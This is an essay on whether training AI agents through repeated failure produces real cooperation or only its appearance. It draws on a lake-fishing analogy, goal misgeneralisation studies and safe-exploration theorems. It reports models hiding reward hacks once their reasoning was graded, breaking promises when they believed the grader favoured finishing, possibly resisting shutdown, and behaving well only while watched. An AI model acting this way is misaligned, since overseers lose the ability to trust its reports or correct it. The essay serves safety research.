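Training favours one policy over another when they earn different rewards. These three policies earn the same catch over the same long life, so further training on the same lake would not favour any of them. They behave differently only when something about the lake changes.

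| Change | Steward | Survivalist | Avoider |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warden restocks the lake every night, so it can't collapse | Still leaves the others their share | Has no more reason to hold back | Still takes 10 tons, because a larger catch would turn the lamp red |
| The fisher gets a boat that can reach another lake | Still takes 10 tons | Can empty this lake and leave | Still takes 10 tons |
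| The lamp breaks and stays dark | Still takes 10 tons | Still takes 10 tons | Has no more reason to hold back |
| The lamp sticks on red | Still takes 10 tons | Still takes 10 tons | Stops fishing and starves beside a full lake |

The avoider does as well as the steward in the first two rows. A developer who removed the threat and saw the fisher go on sharing might wrongly conclude that it cared about its neighbours, when it was only trying to keep a lamp from lighting. The fisher's caution might also wear off if it went on learning under the warden, but that would be forgetting rather than a difference in aims. A real agent could be a mix of these types, such as part steward and part survivalist.

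### Running past the coin

Something like the avoider has appeared in a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while dodging enemies and obstacles. Under the original rules, described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a collision kills the character at once and the coin is the only reward. An agent that dies therefore loses only the coin it might have reached.

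Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

The paper *CoinRun* (2023) indicates how little the coin mattered. A standard agent, trained on 100,000 levels, got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A program that switched at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%, by bumping into it. The paper suggests that the small difference may come entirely from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. If so, the agent applied what it had learned from its many deaths to the new levels, but nothing it had learned about the purpose of the game.

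Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a stand-in for the intended goal when the stand-in is easier to learn or gives more frequent feedback. For example, "go right" is simpler than "find the coin", just as "keep the lamp dark" is simpler than "leave enough for the other four".

The remedy can be a small change in training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels, the agents were much more likely to seek it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original result, then found that agents could locate coins anywhere in a level if the coins' positions had varied within the last 20% of the level during training. A few deaths with a broken lamp might correct the avoider in the same way.

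But a designer has to recognize that an agent might rely on a feature before knowing to vary it in training. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, they chose the gem 89% of the time. A designer who thought of the task as finding lines would have had no reason to include red ones in training. A little variation is not always enough, either. Agents that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept heading for the corner until the cheese's position in training varied over quite a large area around it.

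### A world where nobody can eat alone

A designer could also try to build a world in which surviving requires cooperating. ozb, a forum user, proposes one in *Half-baked alignment idea*. Agents of very different intelligence live together, and almost all of them can expect to meet somebody much cleverer. Food is plentiful, but an agent needs help from others to get it, for instance votes or tokens. Weaker agents can also gang up on a stronger one. ozb hopes that agents will learn to respect weaker beings because they want stronger beings to respect them.

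To make the agents protect people in particular, ozb makes some agents copyable and others not. The program restores copyable agents when they die. The agents that can't be copied represent humans, and every agent loses points whenever one of these is harmed or dies. After training, the result would serve as a fixed "conscience" that sets goals for a separate "brain", such as a language model, which could keep learning.

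A commenter first objects that conditions will change. Once outside, an AI may notice that it can do well without cooperating with humans. The commenter argues that if the AI can still revise its beliefs, its upbringing will soon have no effect, and if it can't, it isn't generally intelligent. The fixed conscience, ozb's answer, deals with forgetting, but it can preserve the survivalist's or the avoider's aim as firmly as the steward's.

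The commenter also doubts that agents would learn real cooperation when they could learn to look cooperative. An agent that finds a new way to deceive the others will prosper until they learn to detect it. ozb replies that genuine altruism is hard to fake, so evolution tends to produce some real altruism, especially where cooperation brings large benefits and there is little competition for food. That may be true of the simulated world, but the commenter worries about what the agents would do afterwards in a place where cooperation brings little benefit and competition is fierce.

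The agents must also recognise a human as something that deserves cooperation, although they have never met one. The same discussion covers how they would classify animals, and whether a much cleverer AI might come to see people the way people see ants. ozb accepts that good treatment of other agents may not transfer to humans, and suggests giving the simulated agents random superficial features so that they learn to judge one another only by their choices. This is the same remedy as moving the coin, and it helps only with the features the designer thought to vary.

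The effect of the rule about uncopyable agents depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose an agent gains 50 points by killing an uncopyable agent for its food, and each of 100 agents loses 10 points for the death. The group loses 1,000 points, but the killer still comes out 40 ahead. This is a form of prisoner's dilemma, and the others have to deter the killer themselves. Watching for killers takes effort, so they will probably settle for a level of vigilance that lets some killers escape.

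With a penalty above 50 points, an agent never gains by killing, even if nobody punishes it. But the penalty is then what deters killing, and the elaborate rules about food and cooperation add little. The penalty also requires the designer to define harm. This is fairly easy in a simulation, where the program registers every death and can subtract points for each one. Outside a simulation, nobody has a complete definition of harm or can detect every instance of it.

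### Whether reward can fix the aim

Silver and Sutton (2025) are more optimistic about learning from consequences. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they predict that AI agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience. They argue that many measurements in the world could serve as rewards, such as health data, exam results, profit and hunger. No single measurement would make an agent do whatever its user wants, so they propose a neural network that selects and combines measurements to suit the user's goal. If the user wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on their heart rate, sleep and step count. The network would then be adjusted according to the user's satisfaction, so a little human feedback could guide a lot of learning.

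This is a more promising way to teach an agent than death, because it can correct the agent many times a day without destroying anything. In a podcast, Silver applied it to the story of an AI that covers the world in paperclips because somebody asked it to make as many as possible. He said that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would notice people's distress at the growing pile of paperclips and change course. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers.

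Byrnes, who has worked for years on the alignment of this type of agent, quotes these remarks and rejects the plan in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He objects partly because the reward can favour the wrong behaviour. An agent that earns reward for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, or force its user to exercise all day. If the reward depends on feedback, the agent could force the user to give good feedback. Letting a network choose among a hundred such measurements doesn't help if each has this flaw.

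He also argues that even a good reward doesn't determine what the agent wants. The reward comes only after the agent acts, so an agent that plans ahead has to judge a plan by its value function, a learned estimate of how good the results will be. Training fits this estimate to situations the agent has already met, so it can be badly wrong about a new kind of plan. Ordinarily the agent would be corrected afterwards, but the correction comes too late if the agent has already rewritten its reward function or copied itself to another computer.

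His clearest example is that many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug, although their brains would reward them for taking it. Their learned values lead them to forgo the reward. Most of us approve of this, but a programmer who had written the reward function would see the agent working against it.

Byrnes expects the default result to be something like the survivalist, only more cunning. He says that if cooperation serves an agent's interests in 95% of situations, the agent won't necessarily cooperate in the other 5%. People tend to assume it will, because most people have innate social drives. Someone who sees an acquaintance queuing for ice cream often feels some urge to join in. An agent without such drives learns only that queuing leads to ice cream, and it will queue if it wants ice cream.

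He is almost certain that if an agent of this kind seemed nice, it would be pretending. That seems too strong. If reward doesn't determine what an agent wants, it guarantees neither selfishness nor kindness, and the CoinRun agents ended up running to a wall that earned them nothing. The weaker conclusion is enough to damage premise 4. A developer can know exactly what an agent was rewarded for, and watch it behave well under that reward, without knowing its aim.

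### Penalties that sometimes miss

An empty lake kills every fisher that depends on it, but most penalties in AI training depend on someone or something noticing the offence. Suppose the warden keeps the lake full, and a patrol kills any fisher it catches taking more than 10 tons. With a discount factor of 0.9, an honest fisher's catch is worth 10/(1 − 0.9), or 100 tons. A poacher takes 20 tons a month and faces a chance d that the patrol catches it at the end of each month, so its catch is worth

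20 / (1 − 0.9(1 − d))

If the patrol catches the agent 5% of the time, poaching is worth about 138 tons. Not poaching is better only when the chance of being caught exceeds 11%, so even the death penalty doesn't deter a poacher that can hide well enough to stay below that rate.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses the training of AI agents in similar terms. An agent earns reward for completing a mission and receives a penalty when an imperfect monitor detects it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule earns more reward overall, even after penalties, training can teach the agent to treat rules as obstacles, when it should treat them as evidence of what the people who wrote them wanted. More training may then reduce safety, because the agent gets better at evading the monitor. Separate alignment training may not solve this, since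 an agent that can recognise such training could learn to obey the rules only during it.

Baum's argument concerns incentives, and an agent won't necessarily find every violation that would benefit it. But Google has seen training change what a model disclosed without stopping the underlying conduct. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analysing a small training run in which the grader could see the model's written reasoning, so training also put pressure on that reasoning. None of Google's production models came from this run.

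During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while the number it did mention fell by only about a tenth. In a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the pressure on its reasoning probably made it mention hacks less often.

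A patrol that punished fishers for talking about poaching would get much the same result. It would also lose one of the few ways of telling a steward from a survivalist, because fishers who look alike from the shore may still give different reasons for what they do. (Hidden problems are also an obstacle to finding alignment by trial and error, which a later section takes up.)

Rewarding a violation can affect other behaviour too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic as evidence that training on overt reward hacking increases misaligned behaviour on unrelated prompts. The paper's explanation is that the model comes to treat the approval of its grader, the program that scores its work, as a target separate from doing the task properly.

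One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions say that the shortcut is acceptable. The model may still take the shortcut, but doing so no longer violates its instructions. Højmark and colleagues report that this partly reduces the harm but can still produce unwanted behaviour elsewhere. The result is curious for the argument from repeated death because the act and its reward can stay the same while the lesson changes, apparently depending on how the model interprets the act.

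### Self-preservation as a by-product

Training by repeated death teaches an agent to stay alive more directly than it teaches it to cooperate. This is a problem for AI because permanently switching a system off kills it in the sense used here. The survivalist would have a clear reason to resist being switched off. The avoider would have no such reason, because an off switch looks nothing like a red lamp. It may be the safest of the three in this one respect.

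The steward has no objection if it believes the lake will be fine without it. If it thinks the other fishers will ruin the lake as soon as it is gone, it has as much reason to resist as the survivalist. An agent can therefore come to protect itself without valuing its own survival, because most long-term aims are easier to achieve if the agent is still around. Byrnes says a capable planner that expects its programmers to intervene is like someone who packs a lunch in case the cafeteria is closed.

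Ordinary training may also favour agents that want to stay in use. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that an AI needn't care about reward itself. It might want training to reinforce each of its actions, or it might want developers to deploy it whether or not it earns any reward. Both goals are simple and lead to good performance across many training tasks, so the scores would not reveal them. Some evaluations have found models acting to avoid shutdown, and Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* mentions existing models that may prefer not to be retired.

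A developer could try to offset this by setting the reward so that shutdown is worth exactly as much as continuing, which would give the survivalist no reason to resist it. But the argument from repeated death relies on death being worse than continuing. The agent would therefore have to treat starvation and shutdown as quite different events, even in situations where its training never required it to tell them apart.

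### How cooperation could become an aim after all

None of this rules out the outcome that premise 4 requires. Agents sometimes keep pursuing something that was once only a means to reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Each chest took a key to open, and only opening chests earned reward. When they changed the mazes to have twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless and the delay reduced its discounted reward.

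If an agent comes to value cooperation itself, as the agent trained to open chests came to value keys, it might go on cooperating after it no longer needed to in order to survive. Langosco and colleagues give a similar account of people, who tend to care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible, although evolution selected for descendants. But training may turn any useful means into an aim. In Rehm's harshest fishery the useful means was expelling a neighbour, and it would not be reassuring if agents kept doing that for its own sake.

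Human kindness is the best evidence that an agent can keep an aim when nobody is supervising it. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes imagines that an all-powerful being offers him a small treat for his spouse in exchange for destroying a planet of peaceful aliens. He would never meet the aliens, and nobody would ever know. He would refuse, and most readers presumably would too.

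His explanation is that human compassion responds to the thought of suffering, so the offer has consequences for him even if nobody finds out. He also thinks that the part of the brain that recognises other people in our thoughts learns only when people are actually present, so the times when nobody is there don't weaken it. An AI whose reward depends only on its visible behaviour has neither protection. Each time it breaks a rule undetected and gains by it, training strengthens the habit.

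In the lake example, this would mean a fisher that learned about its neighbours only while it was among them, and couldn't unlearn its concern for them during the warden's nightly restocking. Such a fisher might well become a steward. Byrnes says that neither he nor anyone else knows how to write such a reward function. Death isn't one, because whether an agent dies depends only on its actions, not its motives.

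Once an agent has an aim, it may also defend it. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become someone who wants them. An agent that had come to value cooperation early on could similarly avoid situations where betrayal would be rewarded, and so keep training from changing its values. An agent with a bad aim could escape correction the same way. Byrnes thinks that long training tends to pull an agent's desires closer to whatever produces its reward. If he is right, a developer who keeps killing agents until they stop making mistakes may be turning agents that happened to value cooperation into agents that cooperate only to survive.

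Today's language models give more grounds for optimism, as Byrnes allows. They get much of their character by imitating human text, so he counts their apparent niceness as some evidence that it is real. He makes an exception for the growing part of training that rewards success at tasks, where he sees more ruthless behaviour. Still, in 2025 he expected companies to correct the dishonesty of models such as OpenAI's o3 by ordinary means. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) mentions a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This improvement in behaviour does not show what the models value, since all three fishers also behaved well.

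### How to tell the fishers apart

The steward holds back so that the others don't go short, the survivalist so that it doesn't die, and the avoider so that the lamp doesn't turn red. An experimenter can remove one of these reasons, keep the other two, and see whose catch goes up. If a fisher takes more only after learning that its neighbours have food from elsewhere, it was probably a steward.

Højmark and colleagues did something close to this with language models, testing whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They took saved versions of o3 from early and late in a capability-focused training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and a second copy on documents in which the two preferences were swapped.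 They didn't put these claims in the prompt because a model might disbelieve them there or realise it was being tested.

In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could finish its work only by using that tool. The table shows how often each version broke its promise, over about 300 trials per condition.

| Version of o3 | When it believed the grader rewarded finishing | When it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
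|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that valued honesty for its own sake would have kept its promise in both columns. One that wanted to please OpenAI's leadership would have broken it more often in the second column, where the leadership wanted the task finished. The late version broke it less often there, so its honesty depended mainly on the grader. It resembles the survivalist, except that it avoids a low score instead of death.

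The same pattern appeared in choices with no moral content, such as which of two equivalent ways to write a loop. Over the training run, the model's choices increasingly favoured the grader over users, the leadership and a fictional European law, while its choices between those other authorities changed much less. In gpt-oss-120b, a different model, training in reward hacking raised the shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that a model of this kind may keep its promises only because it infers that somebody is grading honesty, and may stop when it detects that nobody is watching.

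Trial and error doesn't always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Olmo and o3 were trained differently, so both results may be right. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Applied to agents that learn from deaths, it might show whether the deaths were leading them to value cooperation or only to avoid the penalty.

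Testing a model by changing its beliefs can't show whether it wants its grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim. Models also sometimes recognize such experiments as tests when the conflict appears in the prompt. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues reproduce, a model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. A survivalist that suspected a test would likewise take its 10 tons and wait.

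Developers could actually remove the threat and observe what the agent does. This experiment is easy and informative in a simulated lake, but if they ran it on the only real lake, a survivalist would reveal its motive by emptying the lake.

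## What changes when an error cannot be undone

That experiment does no lasting harm on a simulated lake because the program can refill the lake afterwards. Premise 5 requires that every death the agent learns from also do no lasting harm, which depends on whether the damage ever stops growing.

Some mistakes cause a fixed loss. Suppose the lone fisher takes 90 tons from a full lake when it should have taken 50. If it then waits, the remaining 10 tons grow to 80 over three months, and in the fourth month it can take 30 tons and leave 50 to refill the lake. It has caught 120 tons in four months, and a sustainable fisher would have caught 200. If it fishes sustainably from then on, the loss stays at 80 tons, which averages 0.08 tons a month over 1,000 months.

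Emptying the lake brings in 100 tons at once and nothing afterwards. After 1,000 months, the fisher is 49,900 tons behind one that catches 50 tons every month, and the gap grows by another 50 tons each month.

Regret is the reward a learner loses compared with a reference policy, which here is the best one. If total regret grows more slowly than time, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero, and researchers count the agent as having learned its environment. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines a trap as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow in proportion to time, which makes such learning impossible. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call an error that nothing can repair a "catastrophe". For example, a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.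 Plaut and colleagues also count loss of control over AI as a catastrophe.

In a middle case, somebody can rescue the agent, but doing so takes substantial resources. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes a reset as a mechanism that "forgives" a mistake, and proposes judging a learning algorithm by both its regret and the number of resets it uses. The benchmark is a policy that does as well as possible without resets, since the finished policy won't have them.

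Rescuing an agent doesn't always teach it to avoid needing rescue, though. In *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction* (2023), an agent that needs a reset earns no reward for the rest of the episode, and its actions can affect where the next episode starts. The paper assumes that every episode starts from a state where the agent could avoid a reset if it knew how. If this were guaranteed only for the first episode, then for any algorithm there would be some problem in which the agent kept needing resets indefinitely. For example, a fisher could poison its lake so badly in the first year that the warden had to rescue the fisher every year from then on.

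### Heaven or Hell

An agent has two buttons and has never pressed either. One gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other gives a reward of 0 forever. The agent doesn't know which is which, and it can't undo its choice once it has pressed one.

Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, call this problem "heaven and hell". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits it to a 2005 work by Hutter, the inventor of AIXI. If the two arrangements are equally likely, the agent has an even chance of losing everything, so its expected regret over T steps is T/2. No algorithm can do better, even one that knows everything about the problem except which button is good. More computing power doesn't help, because the agent has no information about which button to choose.

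A single reset makes the problem trivial. The agent presses a button and, if it lands in hell, starts again and presses the other one, so it dies at most once. The argument from repeated death is most convincing in this case, but it depends entirely on the reset.

The agent can't avoid the risk by waiting, either. In Kosoy's version, the agent has two actions. In one world, the first action earns a reward of 1 each time the agent takes it, and the second sends the agent to a trap. In the other world, the actions are swapped. Waiting has to be one of these two actions, so it is fatal in one of the two worlds.

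Real agents often have a third option that they know to be tolerable. Suppose a third button pays 0.5 per step and leaves the other two available. An agent that always presses it will certainly survive, but it will fall behind the best policy by 0.5 at every step, because one of the other two buttons leads to heaven. As Plaut and colleagues explain, an untried action could lead to paradise, so the agent can't neglect it, but it could also lead to disaster, so the agent can't risk it.

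### How the usual guarantees get round it

Many theorems in reinforcement learning guarantee that an algorithm will learn to do well. They all have to deal with Heaven or Hell, and most do so by assuming that it does not occur.

One way is to assume that the environment has no traps. Osband and Van Roy list several versions of this assumption. One is that the environment is "communicating", which means that for any two states, some policy leads from one to the other. A lake that always recovers if the fisher leaves it alone for long enough would qualify.

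Even then, mistakes cost more when recovery is slow. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a lower limit on the regret that any algorithm can guarantee in the worst case. Over m steps, in an environment with S states and A actions, it is of the order of

√(S × A × d × m)

where d, the diameter, measures how long it takes to get between the two states that are furthest apart, by the fastest route. Quadrupling the recovery time therefore doubles the limit. A trap is the extreme case in which the diameter is infinite. A long enough recovery has much the same effect, since a fish stock that needs fifty years to return is a trap for a fisher who will retire in twenty.

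Another way is to assume resets, as in most of the experiments so far. If every episode starts from a full lake, a collapse only cuts that episode short.

The least obvious way is to change what counts as success. Some definitions compare the agent only with what the best policy could achieve from the agent's present position, however it got there. Once a lake is dead, a fisher catches nothing, but neither would anyone else, so the fisher is doing as well as possible. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent that enters Hell counts as successful under such a definition.

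Kosoy adds that algorithms built to achieve low regret in this forgiving sense, for a wide enough range of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter. They typically take occasional random actions to learn, so if a fatal action is always available, they will eventually choose it at random.

According to Kosoy, most methods with theoretical guarantees assume either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes during training are acceptable. The argument from repeated death relies on the second assumption. Kosoy rejects both assumptions for controlling a spacecraft or performing surgery when no simulator captures enough of the real task to train the algorithm in it.

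### Why guaranteed success is fatal

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that aiming to learn to do well eventually is dangerous for an agent with no resets, even if it does not have to keep regret low along the way.

An agent is "strongly asymptotically optimal" if its expected future reward approaches, over time, the best still possible from its current position. This must happen with probability 1 in every computable environment, meaning every world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. An agent in a trap can satisfy this definition because it is compared only with what is still possible from inside the trap.

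The theorem needs one assumption about the real world, which Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven". Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the assumption is that no course of action leads to nearly maximal rewards forever. The agent may still get a reward of 1 infinitely often, as long as enough lower rewards come in between. Under this assumption, any given event is certain to either happen or become inaccessible. The agent will therefore either be destroyed or reach a point after which it never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause its own destruction.

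The proof compares the real world with an imaginary one. Suppose the agent lives near an unlabelled lever, pulls it ten times to no great benefit, and never pulls it again. Now imagine a world identical to the real one except that the eleventh pull brings maximal rewards forever. Because the agent never makes that pull, it would have the same experiences in both worlds and behave the same way in both. In the imaginary world it would miss those rewards, and its expected reward would never approach the best possible. But the imaginary world is computable, so the agent's guarantee of approaching the best possible reward has to hold there too. The agent must therefore pull the lever an eleventh time.

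The same reasoning applies to a twelfth pull and every later one, so the agent must keep pulling the lever forever. More generally, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, the agent must try every computable course of action, of any finite length, infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues call this the "Try Everything" lemma.

Suppose a course of action has at least a probability ε > 0 of destroying the agent each time, and the opportunity to take it keeps coming up. The chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, and the agent will make infinitely many attempts. The fisher with one lake would eventually have to empty it to find out whether doing so would fill it with fish forever.

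One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent would have had to jump to find out. He never did, and it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous.

The theorem still applies to an agent that explores less and less often. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced Inq, the first agent that meets the definition. Inq explores more when it expects to learn more, so its probability of exploring falls to zero as it runs out of things to learn. But an agent whose probability of exploring falls to zero can still explore infinitely often, for example if it explores with probability 1/t at step t.

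A weaker definition of success helps only slightly. If the agent only has to approach the optimum on average over its lifetime, the theorem allows it to survive where it could still be destroyed, as long as opportunities for destruction don't keep arising at a steady rate.

Cohen and colleagues use the word "incapacitated" because an advanced agent in the real world that could no longer destroy itself would have lost much of its power to act. They mention that staff at mental hospitals know a patient can use even a pen for self-destruction. But a chess program can't destroy itself by playing chess, and they agree that nobody would call it incapacitated, so the theorem is alarming only for agents with enough freedom to get themselves killed.

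### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to agents that are guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal, and an agent without that guarantee can survive. AIXI, the idealised agent described earlier, isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring when it decides that further exploration isn't worthwhile.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that has two actions. The familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5. The unfamiliar one gives nothing until some unknown date, then a reward of 1 from that date on. The agent starts with a 50% belief that the date will never come and spreads the other 50% over possible dates, favoring earlier ones. Its discount factor is 0.9. At the start, trying the unfamiliar action once and going back if it fails is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes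 99% sure that the date will never come. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent gives up.

An agent that stops exploring may be wrong to stop, and would then never find a better way to live. Cohen and colleagues still call stopping reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop exploring. Whether the agent stops before or after the fatal experiment depends on its initial beliefs, as with the AIXI agent that stayed away from the cliff.

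An agent can also escape the theorem by ruling out some worlds in advance. A fisher that is certain dead lakes stay dead has no reason to test whether they recover. Finally, an agent can let a mentor explore for it, which is the remedy Cohen and colleagues propose.

The theorem also doesn't specify when an agent will destroy itself. An agent that worked well for a billion years first would still satisfy it, and a developer might find that acceptable. To learn how long an agent is likely to last, we need to know how large its risks are and how quickly they fall.

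### How small risks add up

An agent with a 1% risk of death per trial has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of surviving 100 trials. Its chance of surviving 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. Any constant risk, however small, makes eventual death certain. The agent has a chance of surviving forever only if it reduces its risk per trial fast enough.

Suppose the risk at trial n is 1/(n + 1), so that it starts at 1/2, then falls to 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance of surviving N trials is

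1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × N/(N + 1) = 1/(N + 1)

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. By trial 1,000 the risk is down to about 0.1%, but the agent is still doomed.

If the risk at trial n is 1/(n + 1)² instead, it starts at 1/4 and falls to 1/9 and 1/16. The chance of surviving N trials is then (N + 2)/(2N + 2), which never drops below one half.

| Trials | Constant risk of 1% | Risk of 1/(n + 1) | Risk of 1/(n + 1)² |
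|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9% | 54.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 1% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| For ever | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The last two columns differ in whether their risks have a finite sum. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit, while 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... stays below 0.65. An agent has some chance of surviving forever only if its risks have a finite sum and none of them is a certainty. In the last column, nearly all the danger comes early, so an agent that has survived 100 trials has a 99% chance of never dying.

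An agent's risk estimates follow the slower sequence, 1/(n + 1), for as long as it survives if it begins by treating every level of constant risk as equally likely, as in Ćirković and colleagues' model of disasters. The estimates fall towards zero, but the agent should still expect to die eventually. After n safe trials, it should give itself only about an even chance of surviving another n. Survival alone therefore never justifies confidence about the long run, even for an agent that interprets its experience correctly.

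A learner that keeps learning after it dies can eliminate a risk completely by never repeating the action that killed it, once it knows which action that was. ShieldPPO's list of forbidden moves worked this way. An agent with one life has to reduce its risks without the fatal experience that would show it which ones to remove.

### What a penalty for death buys

A large penalty for death solves the problem only up to a point. If the penalty is finite, an agent that maximises reward will still accept death whenever the reward it gets in return outweighs the penalty.

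An agent that earns 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.99 has a return of 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100, if it lives forever. If it dies at the end of the present step, it keeps that step's reward and loses the remaining 99 in discounted future reward. A 1% risk of death therefore lowers its expected return by 0.99, so it will accept the risk for any bonus larger than that, and a bonus of 2 is about twice as much as it needs.

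If the same offer is open at every step, the agent will take it every time. Repeating the gamble is worth about 151, compared with 100 for playing safe, although it gives the agent a 63% chance of dying within 100 steps. The agent is choosing correctly by its own measure, which ranks a short life with high rewards above a longer one with modest rewards.

If the designer adds a penalty of 10,000 for dying, a 1% risk of death lowers the agent's expected return by about 101, so the agent turns down the bonus of 2. But a risk of 1 in 10,000 lowers it by only about 1.01, so the agent accepts. If it takes that risk at every step, it has a 63% chance of dying within 10,000 steps. The penalty makes the agent live about a hundred times longer, which may well be worth having, but the agent will still risk death for the bonus when the risk is small enough.

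An infinite penalty doesn't work either. Almost anything an agent can do in the real world carries a tiny chance of disaster, so every option would be infinitely bad, and the agent would have no basis for choosing between them.

The alternative is a hard limit, which forbids an action however large its reward. If the program doesn't let a fisher leave fewer than 5 tons in the lake, no bonus can change that. But somebody has to know that the collapse point is 5 tons. Plaut and colleagues find that research on safety constraints mostly assumes such knowledge. Some of this research supposes that the agent knows exactly which actions are catastrophic. Other work gives the agent a policy that is already completely safe and also resets the agent periodically. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* notes that earlier methods for learning without resets also needed detailed knowledge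 of the possible environments, so that the agent could avoid every action that was risky in any of them.

When nobody knows exactly where the danger is, a designer can limit the probability of disaster. One method that Cohen and colleagues list allows only actions from which the agent can probably return to its present state. The remaining risk accumulates over many actions. If the limit permits a risk of 0.1% per action, an agent that uses its full allowance has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 actions.

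A limit on the total risk over the agent's whole life would work. The designer could allow a 0.5% risk of death on the first risky action, 0.25% on the second, and keep halving the allowance after that. These risks add up to 1%, so the agent has at least a 99% chance of surviving for ever. But by its tenth risky action it can accept a risk of only about 1 in 100,000, and soon afterwards it has to refuse anything that isn't practically certain to be safe.

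A budget like this also requires someone to measure risks of 1 in 100,000, and that is hard to do by testing.

### What a clean record proves

If the risk of failure is p per trial, the chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small risks, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the risk is below about 3/n. At that confidence level, a hundred trials without a failure rule out risks above about 3%, and about three million are needed to show that the risk is below one in a million.

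In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

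By 2015 Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, with no deaths. Under the same rule, that record ruled out only a death rate more than about 210 times the human one. The absence of deaths was therefore hardly evidence that the cars drove very well, though they may have.

If the cars do sometimes kill people, measuring how often would take even longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that means 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would have to drive even farther to produce 96 deaths, so measuring their death rate would take longer.

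Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't do enough test-driving before they sell self-driving cars to show that the cars are safe in terms of deaths. Less serious failures are easier to study because they are more common. A few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars cause no more injuries than human drivers do.

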